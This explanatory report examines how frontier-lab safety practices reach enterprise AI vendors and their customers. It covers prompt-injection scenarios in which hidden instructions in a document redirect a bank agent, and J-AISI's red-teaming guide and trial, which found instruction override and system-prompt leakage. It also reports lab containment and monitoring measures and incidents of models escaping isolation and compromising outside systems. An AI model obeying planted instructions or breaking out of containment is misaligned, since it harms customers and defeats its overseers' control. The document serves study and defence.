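# How safety practices spread from frontier AI labs to enterprise AI vendors

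## Enterprise AI vendors and the safety practices of frontier labs

Red-teaming, safety evaluation and incident reporting are ways of learning how an AI system fails, ideally before it hurts anyone. A handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, did much to shape how these practices are used in AI today. Most businesses never deal with those companies and instead buy AI from software firms, IT integrators, telecoms companies and industrial groups, which build products on the large models or train smaller ones of their own. A firm can easily get access to another firm's model through a contract and a network connection, but it doesn't automatically adopt the testing and reporting practices that the model's developer built up around it.

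### A bank's customer-service agent

Salesforce, an American company whose software many firms use to keep customer records, sells Agentforce, a platform that organisations use to set up AI agents. These agents take actions through software tools with limited human involvement. One of the models behind Agentforce is Anthropic's Claude, which Salesforce offers to banks and other regulated businesses through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models (Salesforce, 2025).

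Suppose a bank sets up such an agent for customer service, and a customer types that she has lost her card. Agentforce combines her message with the bank's instructions and any account data the bank has let it fetch, and sends all of this to Claude. Claude returns either a reply or a request to use a tool, such as the one that blocks a card. Agentforce carries out the request if the agent's permissions allow it. At least four organisations are involved in that exchange, and each controls something different.

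| Part of the agent | Who controls it | A fault that could start there |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Anthropic trains it; Amazon runs it | Claude obeys an instruction that a fraudster hid in an uploaded document |
| Instructions | The bank, on top of Salesforce's defaults | The agent quotes a fee that the bank dropped last year |
| Tools | Salesforce supplies the standard ones; the bank adds its own | The card-blocking tool never checks who is asking |
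| Permissions | The bank, through Salesforce's settings | The agent can open other customers' accounts |
| Logs | Salesforce's platform stores them; the bank decides who reads them | A week of wrong answers goes unnoticed |

The product includes the model, which is the trained network in the top row of the table, along with everything in the other rows, the data and the interface. The bank also has some say in which model it uses. *Supported Models*, in Salesforce's developer documentation, lists Amazon's Nova models alongside Claude, and customers can bring a model from elsewhere for custom actions.

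The lost card case is invented but plausible. Toyota's North American arm plans to use Agentforce with Claude to schedule appointments and manage loan cars, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Financial firms seem to have started with tools for their staff rather than their customers. RBC Wealth Management uses Agentforce with Claude to prepare its advisers for meetings, according to Anthropic, and Chiba Bank in Japan adopted the financial-services version of Agentforce to support its sales staff, according to Salesforce.

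Both Salesforce and Anthropic advertise that all of Claude's traffic stays inside Salesforce's private cloud. A bank has good reasons to want this, but it probably also means that Anthropic cannot monitor the bank's conversations for signs of trouble as it could on its own service, so Salesforce or the bank would have to notice any failures.

### Labs, vendors and deployers

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. An enterprise AI vendor, or vendor for short, sells AI products or services to organisations and does not train frontier models. A deployer is an organisation that uses a vendor's AI product in its own work. In the example, Anthropic is the frontier lab, Salesforce is the vendor and the bank is the deployer. Policy documents may define these terms differently. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* counts any organisation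 that serves models or AI applications to end users as a deployer, which would include both Salesforce and the bank. OpenAI uses a separate term, inference provider, for a company that hosts and runs models, as Amazon does in the example.

Frontier labs sometimes sell directly to enterprises, without a vendor in between. MUFG Bank, one of Japan's largest banks, signed a contract with OpenAI to give ChatGPT Enterprise to all of its roughly 35,000 staff from January 2026 (MUFG, *AIを活用した業務改革およびリテール領域の新サービス創出に向けた取り組みについて*, 2025).

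Some firms fit more than one of these labels. Amazon hosts Claude, trains Nova and sells both. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud, trains its own models, and sells Copilot Studio, a tool for building business agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, lists Copilot Studio among 13 "enterprise workflow agents". For companies this large, the right label depends on their role in the product being discussed.

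IBM, Cohere, NEC and Preferred Networks train language models below the frontier and sell them to organisations. They count as vendors here, but unlike Salesforce, they cannot rely on another developer's safety tests. A firm that rents Claude can rely on the tests Anthropic ran before release, and nearly all the agents in the survey use models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A firm that sells a model it trained from scratch must itself run any test that needs access to the training process or to the model without its safeguards.

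### Red-teaming, evaluation and incident reporting

In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model or product behave harmfully so that its developers can fix the faults. It is valuable because it finds failures that nobody had thought to list. Before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, more than 100 outside red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, spent several months testing versions of the model from different stages of training. OpenAI describes this work in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a collection of companies' answers about how they manage AI risk.

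An evaluation is a repeatable test that measures a capability, a hazard or how well a safeguard works. A developer can run it again on the next version of a model to see whether the results improved or worsened, which a red-teamer's chance discovery does not allow. OpenAI, for instance, replays recorded sessions from Codex, its coding assistant, to measure how a new model tends to behave before staff use it in their daily work.

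An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a set limit, and a near miss is one in which it almost did. Incident reporting means recording such events and telling the people who can act on them, whether colleagues, customers, a regulator or the public. It reveals problems that testing missed, and if one firm discloses a problem, another can fix the same weakness before it causes an incident.

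All three practices can apply to the model or to the product, and the two are easily confused. A red-teamer at Anthropic might try to get Claude to give instructions for growing a pathogen, while a red-teamer at the bank would try to get the agent to reveal another customer's balance. Anthropic's testing would not fix a leak of balances, because that fault lies in permissions that Anthropic never sees.

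### What frontier labs do in late 2026

The labs' current practice is the natural standard for judging vendors, but the comparison needs some care because much of that practice addresses dangers that vendors do not create.

A frontier lab's safety practices center on its safety framework, the company's written rules for what it will do when a model becomes dangerous. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the company tests each model for hazardous capabilities and compares the results with two thresholds, High and Critical. It does not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the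 board oversees the decisions. In September 2026, OpenAI placed a model at the Critical level for the first time. Its *Path to Astra* describes a system that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

Frameworks of this kind are designed for catastrophic harms. The severe harms in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Enterprise customers have to worry about much smaller failures, such as a bank's agent misquoting a mortgage rate to a few thousand people. A vendor that copied the framework word for word would have very little protection against such failures.

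OpenAI described its day-to-day controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarises them in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The company divides a model's life into research, use by its own staff, and release to outsiders, and a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies on containment and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm by itself. Models train without an internet connection, monitors cover everything they produce, and a central control can halt their output within 35 seconds of an order. Once staff use a model in real work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so OpenAI relies more on alignment, continued monitoring, and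 classifiers, automatic filters that block dangerous requests and actions. After public release, OpenAI also investigates past activity across accounts to find people who misuse the model.

A vendor that rents its model has no research stage to contain, but it has rough counterparts to the later stages. It can try an agent with its own staff before selling it, and it can keep monitoring the product afterwards if its contracts let it see the logs.

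The labs also publish system cards around the time of release, describing a system's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. A system card is probably the fullest description a vendor will get of the model inside its own product. OpenAI publishes system cards for its most advanced models and has outside parties test the most capable of them.

Safety cases are newer and less settled. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes them as comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, of the sort other safety-critical industries use. A safety case has to argue from test results to the conclusion that going ahead is acceptable, whereas a system card can list the results and leave readers to judge them. OpenAI thinks structured documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning,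 the trial-and-error stage of training. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

### Outside assessors inside the labs

Until recently, an outside tester typically received a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and many depend as much on the procedures and controls around the model as on the model itself. Apollo, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, has an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. The argument still seems right, and the part about procedures applies almost unchanged to vendors,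 because a lab's test of Claude cannot show whether a bank's staff respond to alerts.

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this as following from an earlier commitment by the company, and notes that Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic also named SecureBio and Accenture, a consultancy that sells AI services to businesses, as evaluators. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reports the terms for METR in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic likens them to the resident examiners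 whom regulators place in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would catch them. Goodfire studies the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than assessment.

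### Where the labs' own practice falls short

A vendor that matched all these practices would still be copying unfinished work. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of their isolation during an internal cybersecurity test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Much of the regime just described is a response to that incident. In September a model in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the network settings. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitors noticed within 15 minutes, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed models reaching real organisations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

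The outside assessors work under constraints of their own. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot for which Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Critics in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) pointed to the gap. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects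 to deepen the relationships.

Giving outside assessors better access does not ensure that the public sees their evidence. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions on risk and say what kind of evidence was missing. These independent conclusions are useful, but readers cannot check the reasoning behind them.

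### Voluntary and binding rules

Voluntary rules are government guidance without penalties, while binding rules are laws that a regulator or court can enforce. The labs have both legal duties and promises of their own. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet obligations under California's frontier AI law and the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. Its Preparedness Framework also covers internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. The embedded assessors resulted from public pledges that followed a summer of embarrassing incidents.

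Fewer outsiders watch enterprise AI vendors than frontier labs, the vendors' typical failures are smaller and more local, and in some countries, including Japan, government policy on AI relies mainly on guidance. It is therefore an open question whether red-teaming, evaluation and incident reporting reach a vendor like Salesforce, and a bank that uses its products, in a form that still finds faults and gets them fixed. If they do, customers, contracts and reputation may be enough to spread safety norms through the market. If they arrive only as paperwork, or not at all, the case for binding rules is much stronger, although laws can also lead to paperwork that doesn't get faults fixed.

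## Telling adoption from adaptation, token adoption and neglect

Red-teaming can mean several months of work by a hundred outside experts, or an afternoon of a vendor's staff typing rude messages into a chatbot. A firm that does either can truthfully tell customers that it red-teams. Whether a practice has spread beyond the frontier labs therefore depends on what vendors do under its name, and on whether the work still finds faults and gets them fixed.

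### Five ways to respond to a practice

A vendor that learns of a lab's safety practice can respond in roughly five ways.

| Response | What it means | Example from red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Full adoption | The vendor carries out the practice much as a lab would, and it works on the vendor's product | Independent testers attack every version, and the vendor holds back a version with serious faults |
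| Adaptation | The vendor changes the practice, which may or may not keep its safety function | Two engineers from another team attack only the tools that can move money |
| Token adoption | The vendor takes over the name or paperwork without the activity that makes the practice work | A policy promises red-teaming, but nobody does it or nobody acts on the findings |
| Neglect | The practice fits the vendor's role, but the vendor neither carries it out nor claims to | An agent that can make payments goes on sale untested |
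| Justified non-adoption | The practice does not fit the vendor's role | A firm that rents Claude does not test unreleased versions of Claude |

The labels apply to each practice separately, because a vendor can run excellent evaluations and still give customers no way to report an incident.

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered an explanation for token adoption in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations often set up departments, procedures and policies because the people they depend on expect to see them. These formal structures bring legitimacy and resources whether or not they help with the work. Where they get in the way, managers keep them on paper, let staff carry on as before, and avoid close inspection that would expose the gap. A vendor whose customers ask for a red-teaming policy in every tender therefore has more reason to write one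 than to hire red-teamers.

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, 2012) describes a different failure, in which an organisation carries out its policy at real cost but the policy does little for its stated goal. Bromley and Powell expected this to become more common as outsiders demand more accountability. A firm can prove that people did the work much more easily than it can prove that the work helped. For example, a vendor could pay experts every month to ask its expenses agent for nerve-gas recipes and never learn that the agent approves forged receipts. Even if the testers copied a lab's script word for word, this would count as an adaptation that has lost its safety function, because the script does a different job when used on an expenses agent.

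Changing a practice doesn't always weaken it, though. *Made to Fit* (Ansari, Fiss and Zajac, 2010) treats change as a normal part of how practices spread, because a practice rarely suits a new organisation's technology, culture and internal politics straight away. It compares versions of a practice by how faithful they are to the original and how extensively firms apply them, but neither measures safety. A small vendor might borrow one part of a lab's red-teaming, such as hiding hostile instructions in documents, and use it to test only the one tool that can do damage. Its version would be neither faithful nor extensive, but it might still catch most of the faults that matter to its customers.

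Justified non-adoption is the easiest label to abuse, because a firm that skips a practice can always say it is someone else's job. This is valid if the hazard cannot arise in the vendor's part of the system, or if another firm is better placed to deal with it and does so. A vendor that builds on Claude can leave tests for knowledge of pathogens to Anthropic, but it has to test account permissions itself.

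### Five test questions

Five questions help to decide which label fits.

1. What does the vendor test: the model alone, or the product with its instructions, data, tools and permissions?
2. Which harms does it test for, and could its product cause them?
3. Who does the testing, and do they gain from a good result?
4. What does a bad result change?
5. Who sees the result?

The best sign of real adoption is probably whether a bad test result changes what the vendor does. A vendor can satisfy the other signs by hiring well-known testers and publishing a polished summary, and still ship on the planned date whatever the testers find. Convincing evidence would show that a bad result led the vendor to delay a release, remove a tool or narrow a permission. OpenAI's rule for models that reach its High threshold is an example of tying results to decisions.

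Outsiders can rarely observe such decisions, which is one reason to ask who sees the test report. A customer who has read it can check whether a fault it describes is still there. The vendor's engineers also need to see it, because they cannot fix the fault if the legal department files the report away.

The testers can come from inside the firm. A colleague from another team whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch may test a product more critically than a consultant who hopes for another contract next year.

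### Three invented vendors

Suppose one firm rents a model and sells an agent that pays invoices for manufacturers. A second rents a model and sells a chatbot that answers job applicants' questions and ranks their applications. A third, part of a telecoms group, has trained its own small model and sells it as a call-centre agent that can change a customer's tariff or issue a refund.

| | Invoice firm | Recruitment firm | Call-centre firm |
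|---|---|---|---|
| What it tests | The finished agent, with its payment tool | The rented model, without the product's instructions or data | Its own model, with no tools attached |
| Against which harms | Fake invoices, altered bank details, instructions hidden in attachments | Swearing and insults, using 40 prompts from a public list | Abusive language, bias, leaks of personal data |
| By whom | Two engineers from another team and a hired tester | The marketing department | A specialist outside company |
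| What a bad result changes | The release waits for a fix | Nothing | The firm retrains the model |
| Who sees the result | Customers, including a list of unfixed faults | Nobody, though the website mentions red-teaming | Customers, in full |

The invoice firm has adapted red-teaming while keeping its function. Its testing is modest compared with a lab's and doesn't cover biological weapons, but the lab that trained the model has tested for those. The recruitment firm's red-teaming is token adoption. The claim on its website is technically true, because it did send prompts to a model, but nobody tested how the product ranks applicants, where it could do the most harm, and no result could have stopped a release.

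The call-centre firm is harder to classify. It does at least as well as the invoice firm on independence, consequences and openness, and a reader would probably be impressed by its test report. Yet nobody has checked whether a caller can talk the agent into a refund. The firm deserves to count as an adopter of model evaluation, but its failure to red-team the product looks like neglect.

The firm might reply that its customers connect the refund tool to their own billing systems, so testing the connection is their job. That would be justified non-adoption if the contract gives them that job and they have the staff and access to do it. It would not be justified if the firm supplies the tool ready-made and its customers assume that the report covers it. An outsider would have to read the contract to tell these cases apart, because the firm's public documents could look the same in both.

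### The White House commitments as a baseline

Researchers who compare many companies usually have only public documents to work from. They list what a firm should have disclosed and score each firm against that list. The scores show which firms disclosed something specific and let readers compare firms on the same terms, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the work behind a disclosure was any good.

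*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to eight promises about safety, security and public trust. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made these promises in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The September group includes several enterprise AI vendors, so the study is a rare comparison of vendors and frontier labs that made nearly identical promises.

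Wang and colleagues broke the promises down into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on the wording of the commitments, and scored all 16 companies. They accepted as evidence only what a company had itself made public by 31 December 2024. Two of them independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6% and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors. A zero means they did not find sufficient evidence, which is weaker than finding that the company did nothing.

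The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. IBM scored 53%, Salesforce 50% and Cohere 43%. The July signatories averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the September group. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI safety, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other companies.

These two comparisons are almost the same, because the Forum's six members are the July signatories without Inflection. Inflection signed in July, as OpenAI did, but scored 37%, within the September group's range. One company proves little, but its score suggests that being a large frontier company mattered more than signing early.

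Red-teaming showed one of the widest gaps. The commitments listed biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, tool use, self-replication and societal harms such as discrimination. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had red-teamed for all of these. In the September group, Wang and colleagues credited only Nvidia with adequate internal red-teaming. By contrast, all 16 companies had published what their models can do, which also helps market the models.

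All 16 companies also earned the point for joining a forum for sharing safety information, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Wang and colleagues saw no clear sign that members exchanged sensitive information about risks there, and credited only seven companies with belonging to a forum where members did. Such membership is about as close as public data comes to showing token adoption, though the consortium's members may have shared more than outsiders know.

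The study describes companies at the end of 2024, before most of the labs' current controls existed. It is best used as a baseline for how far the vendors trailed at that time.

### Not done, not published or not relevant

A low score in such a study can mean that the firm did not do the work, that it did the work but published too little about it, or that the work did not fit its role. Salesforce, for example, scored zero on all three red-teaming indicators, although it had reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones by the end of 2024. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the internal exercises covered misuse, societal risks and national security, and could not tell how organised the external ones were. Applying the five questions to Salesforce's figures shows that some testing took place, but not whether the testers attacked a model or a finished agent, or whether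 any of the 21 exercises changed a product.

IBM hired an outside company to red-team its Granite models but also got no credit, because it gave no details of how the testing worked. Cohere got credit for taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public event. The scores differ because of what the scorers could see, and IBM's contractor may have done far more or far less than Cohere's volunteers.

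Firm evidence that a company did nothing is scarce because companies seldom announce that they skipped a test. The closest example is Scale AI, which red-teams other developers' models before release and sells services based on that work. Wang and colleagues found no description of internal red-teaming for its own models. A company with those skills and a commercial reason to advertise them would probably have mentioned such work, but the lack of a description doesn't prove that Scale AI didn't do it.

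The scores are hardest to interpret when a commitment doesn't apply to a company. One of the eight commitments concerned the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. Wang and colleagues give two averages for this commitment, 22.9% and 17%, which differ only in how they score Palantir, a data-analysis company. The higher average includes the full three points that their detailed table gives Palantir by default because it is not a frontier developer. The lower one gives it zero, as their summary does, even though the commitment doesn't apply to it. Leaving Palantir out gives 8 of a possible 45 points, or about 18%, which is the fairest of the three figures. The averages of 44.6% and 40.7% for the groups that include Palantir also contain its default points, and drop by about one percentage point without them.

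The vendors also gained default points for watermarking, which means marking AI-made images and audio so that people can recognise them. IBM, Cohere and Salesforce each received four points because their main models produced neither images nor audio. Without the watermarking indicators, Salesforce's score falls from 50% (15 of 30 points) to 42% (11 of 26), and Cohere's falls from 43% to 35%.

A scorer can also mistake adaptation for neglect. IBM and Cohere had both published safety tests of their models, Cohere's on toxic and biased language, but earned no point for safety evaluations because they had not covered dangers such as chemical and biological weapons. For a company selling a model that summarises contracts, testing for toxic and biased output may well be more useful. Wang and colleagues themselves doubt that one list of promises can suit companies with such different roles, and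 recommend tailoring commitments to each company or to its place in the supply chain.

### IBM's lead in the Foundation Model Transparency Index

A year later, a different scoring exercise, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), put an enterprise vendor far ahead of every lab. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main model, covering the data and computing power that went into it, the model itself and its risks, and what happens after release. IBM scored 95, the highest result in the index's three editions. Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), which also sell mainly to businesses, came next. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, and the average was 41.

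The method partly explains the ranking. Wan and colleagues invited 23 companies to fill in a report on themselves, and seven did. For six others, including Anthropic, the researchers compiled reports from public sources. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high on average, partly because they could disclose information outsiders would not have found.

All four companies that the index classes as enterprise-focused (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) wrote their own reports. Self-reporting accounts for some of their lead over the field, but probably not all of it. Among the seven self-reporting companies, the four enterprise firms averaged 68, while Google, Meta and OpenAI averaged 36. Amazon scored only 39, however, so the advantage belongs to IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs.

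These three also chose to take part. Cohere, Adobe, Microsoft and Nvidia declined. One company that refused said it does not see itself as an AI developer, another said this type of transparency is not appropriate for enterprise-focused companies, and a third said its team was too busy. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of invited companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The index therefore shows that a vendor can be very open if it wants to be, but it shows little about how open vendors usually are.

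A developer can also have a high total score but a mediocre one on safety. Writer earned all the points for disclosing the computing power used for its model, but only 40% of the points on risks and 40% on mitigations, the measures a developer takes against those risks. OpenAI's total was half of Writer's, but it earned 60% on risks and 80% on mitigations. A bank choosing a model for its customer-service agent would learn more from the scores on risks and mitigations than from the ranking.

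Of the 13 companies, only IBM, AI21 Labs, Anthropic and OpenAI tested their model's risks before release and published the results at release. IBM was also the only company to release the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests.

IBM scored 53% on the White House promises and later 95 on transparency. It had time to improve in between, and could now supply missing information itself, which may explain part of the difference. The scorers also asked for different things. Wang and colleagues, who scored the promises, wanted results on weapons. Wan and colleagues, who scored transparency, accepted as a risk evaluation IBM's results for Granite on seven kinds of harm, including violence, discrimination and leaks of personal data. The newer standard seems a better fit for an enterprise vendor, but it is also easier to satisfy with good paperwork. Almost all of IBM's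 answers follow the format of the sample answers that the index team had sent out.

Neither study covers deployers. IBM and Writer report that their customers do not tell them how much they use the models or for what purpose, and a disclosure about Granite cannot show how an agent built on it behaves inside a bank. The AI Agent Index by Staufer and colleagues does at least examine products. The two studies also do not cover any Japanese company, so they provide no evidence about a vendor such as NEC.

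### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul commitments are simpler to check because they include a promise to publish a document. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), 16 companies undertook to publish a framework for managing severe risks from their most advanced models. Four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The signatories also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them.

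According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 12 of the 20 had published a framework by December 2025, and more may have done so since. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) say in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the other eight failed to honour their commitment. Six of those eight had published nothing of the kind: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. But IBM had summarised its existing governance, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices.

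A company can publish a framework and still not meet everything it promised. The Midas Project (2025) concluded that most of the original 16 signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the commitment. Companies can also loosen a framework after publishing it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures proved inadequate, as Zhang and colleagues recount. Anthropic argued that one company cannot solve the problem by holding back while others continue. That may be true, but Anthropic, which published the first such framework, is now committed to doing less after a bad result.

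Results were mixed among companies outside the frontier labs. Cohere, the South Korean internet company Naver, the Emirati technology group G42 and the coding start-up Magic each published a framework. Samsung's document is best described as an adaptation, since it deals with the AI in Samsung's products and leaves unclear how far it covers the severe risks that the promise was about.

IBM's case is less clear. Its Granite 3 model cost about $10 million to build, by its own estimate, and a framework for catastrophic risks might have done very little for the model's users. On safety grounds alone, IBM could fairly argue that its non-adoption was justified. But it had signed a promise to publish a framework, and it could have explained in a few pages why its models fall below any sensible threshold. Cohere, which also sells models to businesses, kept the same promise.

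## Red-teaming in enterprise products

A vendor that advertises red-teaming could mean any of four activities. These activities require different skills and reveal different faults, so a vendor can be good at one without having tried the others.

### Four activities with one name

| Activity | What it can find | What it misses | Possible without the model's weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing for dangerous capabilities | A model that could help someone make a pathogen or break into a network | Faults in the product built on the model | Only in part |
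| Eliciting harmful output | Insults, biased answers, dangerous advice | Harmful actions, such as a payment to the wrong account | Yes |
| Planting text to misdirect an agent | An agent that follows instructions hidden in an email or document | Flaws in the software around the agent | Yes |
| Penetration testing | Weak logins, exposed databases, outdated servers | An agent that misuses access it is supposed to have | Yes, on the vendor's own systems |

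Frontier labs do most of the testing for dangerous capabilities. A lab can test a version of its model that has no safeguards, while a vendor that licenses the model gets only the version with safeguards. If that version refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, the vendor learns that a safeguard worked, but not what the model could do without it.

Testers need no special access to elicit harmful output. They type in requests that the product should refuse and record the replies. This works for a chatbot that only produces text, but an agent can reply politely while doing something harmful with its tools.

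The third activity tests for indirect prompt injection. An agent's model receives the bank's instructions and a customer's uploaded letter as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish commands from other text. A tester hides a harmless instruction in the letter and checks whether the agent follows it. A lab can measure how well its model resists such attacks in general, but the product's tools and permissions determine whether a successful attack could change a customer's address.

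AI products still need penetration testing, a practice much older than generative AI. In February 2026, an AI agent broke into the internal AI platform of the consultancy McKinsey in under two hours, according to Milliman's *Securing AI agents* (2026). The agent exposed 46.5 million chat messages through SQL injection, a well-known flaw that lets an outsider's input run as a database command. Red-teaming that only tested whether the platform's chatbot would say offensive things would probably have missed this flaw.

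### The 15 steps of J-AISI's guide

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) is a government body that writes testing guides and tools but cannot require anyone to use them. Its *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) describes red-teaming in 15 steps for firms that develop or provide products built on language models. Version 1.10, from March 2025, was still current in J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026).

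The first five steps are preparation. Managers approve a proposal (step 1) and secure a budget and staff, hiring outside testers if the firm lacks the skills (step 2). The testers then write a plan after studying the product, including where the model comes from, what it connects to and what each plug-in is allowed to do (step 3). With a commercial model such as Claude, J-AISI expects only black-box testing of the model, in which testers send inputs and observe outputs. With an open model or the firm's own, they can also use its internal workings to design attacks. The testers set up accounts and logs and warn the teams whose alarms they may set off (step 4). They also agree whom to call if a test breaks something or reveals a vulnerability too urgent to wait for the report (step 5).

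In step 6, the testers work out what could go wrong with this product. J-AISI asks them to consider harmful output, misinformation, unfairness, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security and robustness, and to bring in people who know the business. For example, a fraudster might upload a letter with hidden instructions that get the bank's agent to change the address on someone else's account.

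The guide's annex suggests that the team rank these scenarios by scoring each one from 1 to 3 for the attack's feasibility and from 1 to 3 for its impact, then adding the two scores. If the total is 5 or 6, the firm should act on the current system. If it is 3 or 4, the firm can wait until it next replaces the system, and if it is 2, the firm doesn't need to do anything.

In step 7, testers work out how an attacker could carry out each scenario. The hidden instruction has to get past any filter on incoming text, lead the model to request the change of address, and get past any check on the model's output. In step 8, testers carry out the attacks in three rounds. They first run a large collection of known attacks on the model, usually with automated tools, then adapt whatever works to the product, and finally attack the product as a whole. J-AISI cautions that automated tools wrongly count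 many attacks as successful, so an expert has to check the reported successes by hand. The testers keep records throughout (step 9) and afterwards have the temporary accounts deleted and the defences switched back on (step 10).

The last five steps are meant to get the faults fixed. The testers analyse the results (step 11) and write a report, which the product's managers check for factual errors (step 12). The managers then write a final report on what the faults could mean for the business (step 13) and draw up an improvement plan for the firm's leaders to approve (step 14). Finally, the firm follows up on the fixes and tests again if necessary (step 15).

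This is a sound method for a vendor, mainly because J-AISI insists on testing the whole product. It notes that a well-tested model from an outside supplier does not make the product around it secure. The final steps are weaker because the people responsible for the product decide how serious its faults are, and the red team disbands once leaders approve the plan for fixing them, before anyone has shown that the fixes work. J-AISI recommends a retest only where necessary, so a firm could follow all 15 steps and still leave a serious fault only partly fixed.

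### A trial on a staff chatbot

For version 1.10, J-AISI tried the method on a real system and published the paperwork as an example. The target was a chatbot that a company's staff use for security-related work. It searches an internal database and passes the documents it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. J-AISI's final report lists a four-month schedule and 17 participants, more people than a small vendor would find it easy to spare. Five of them planned and carried out the attacks.

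The team wrote seven risk scenarios and 21 attack scenarios, and ran 18 of the attack scenarios. The testers first tried about 10,000 known attacks on the language model alone. They then attacked the whole system with 100 procedures, of which 61 were prepared, 12 were adapted and 27 were new. Six procedures succeeded, and a seventh may have.

The testers traced the seven results to three weaknesses. Users could override the chatbot's instructions, the system did not properly screen out confidential documents, and it might reveal its hidden instructions. Only one of the new procedures pointed to the last weakness, so a team that ran only its prepared list would have missed it. The final report rates the first two weaknesses medium and the third low, and concludes that none needs an urgent fix.

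The finding about confidential documents depends on the testers' assumption that someone had filed one in the wrong place. The trial therefore shows what could follow from such a mistake but not how likely the mistake is.

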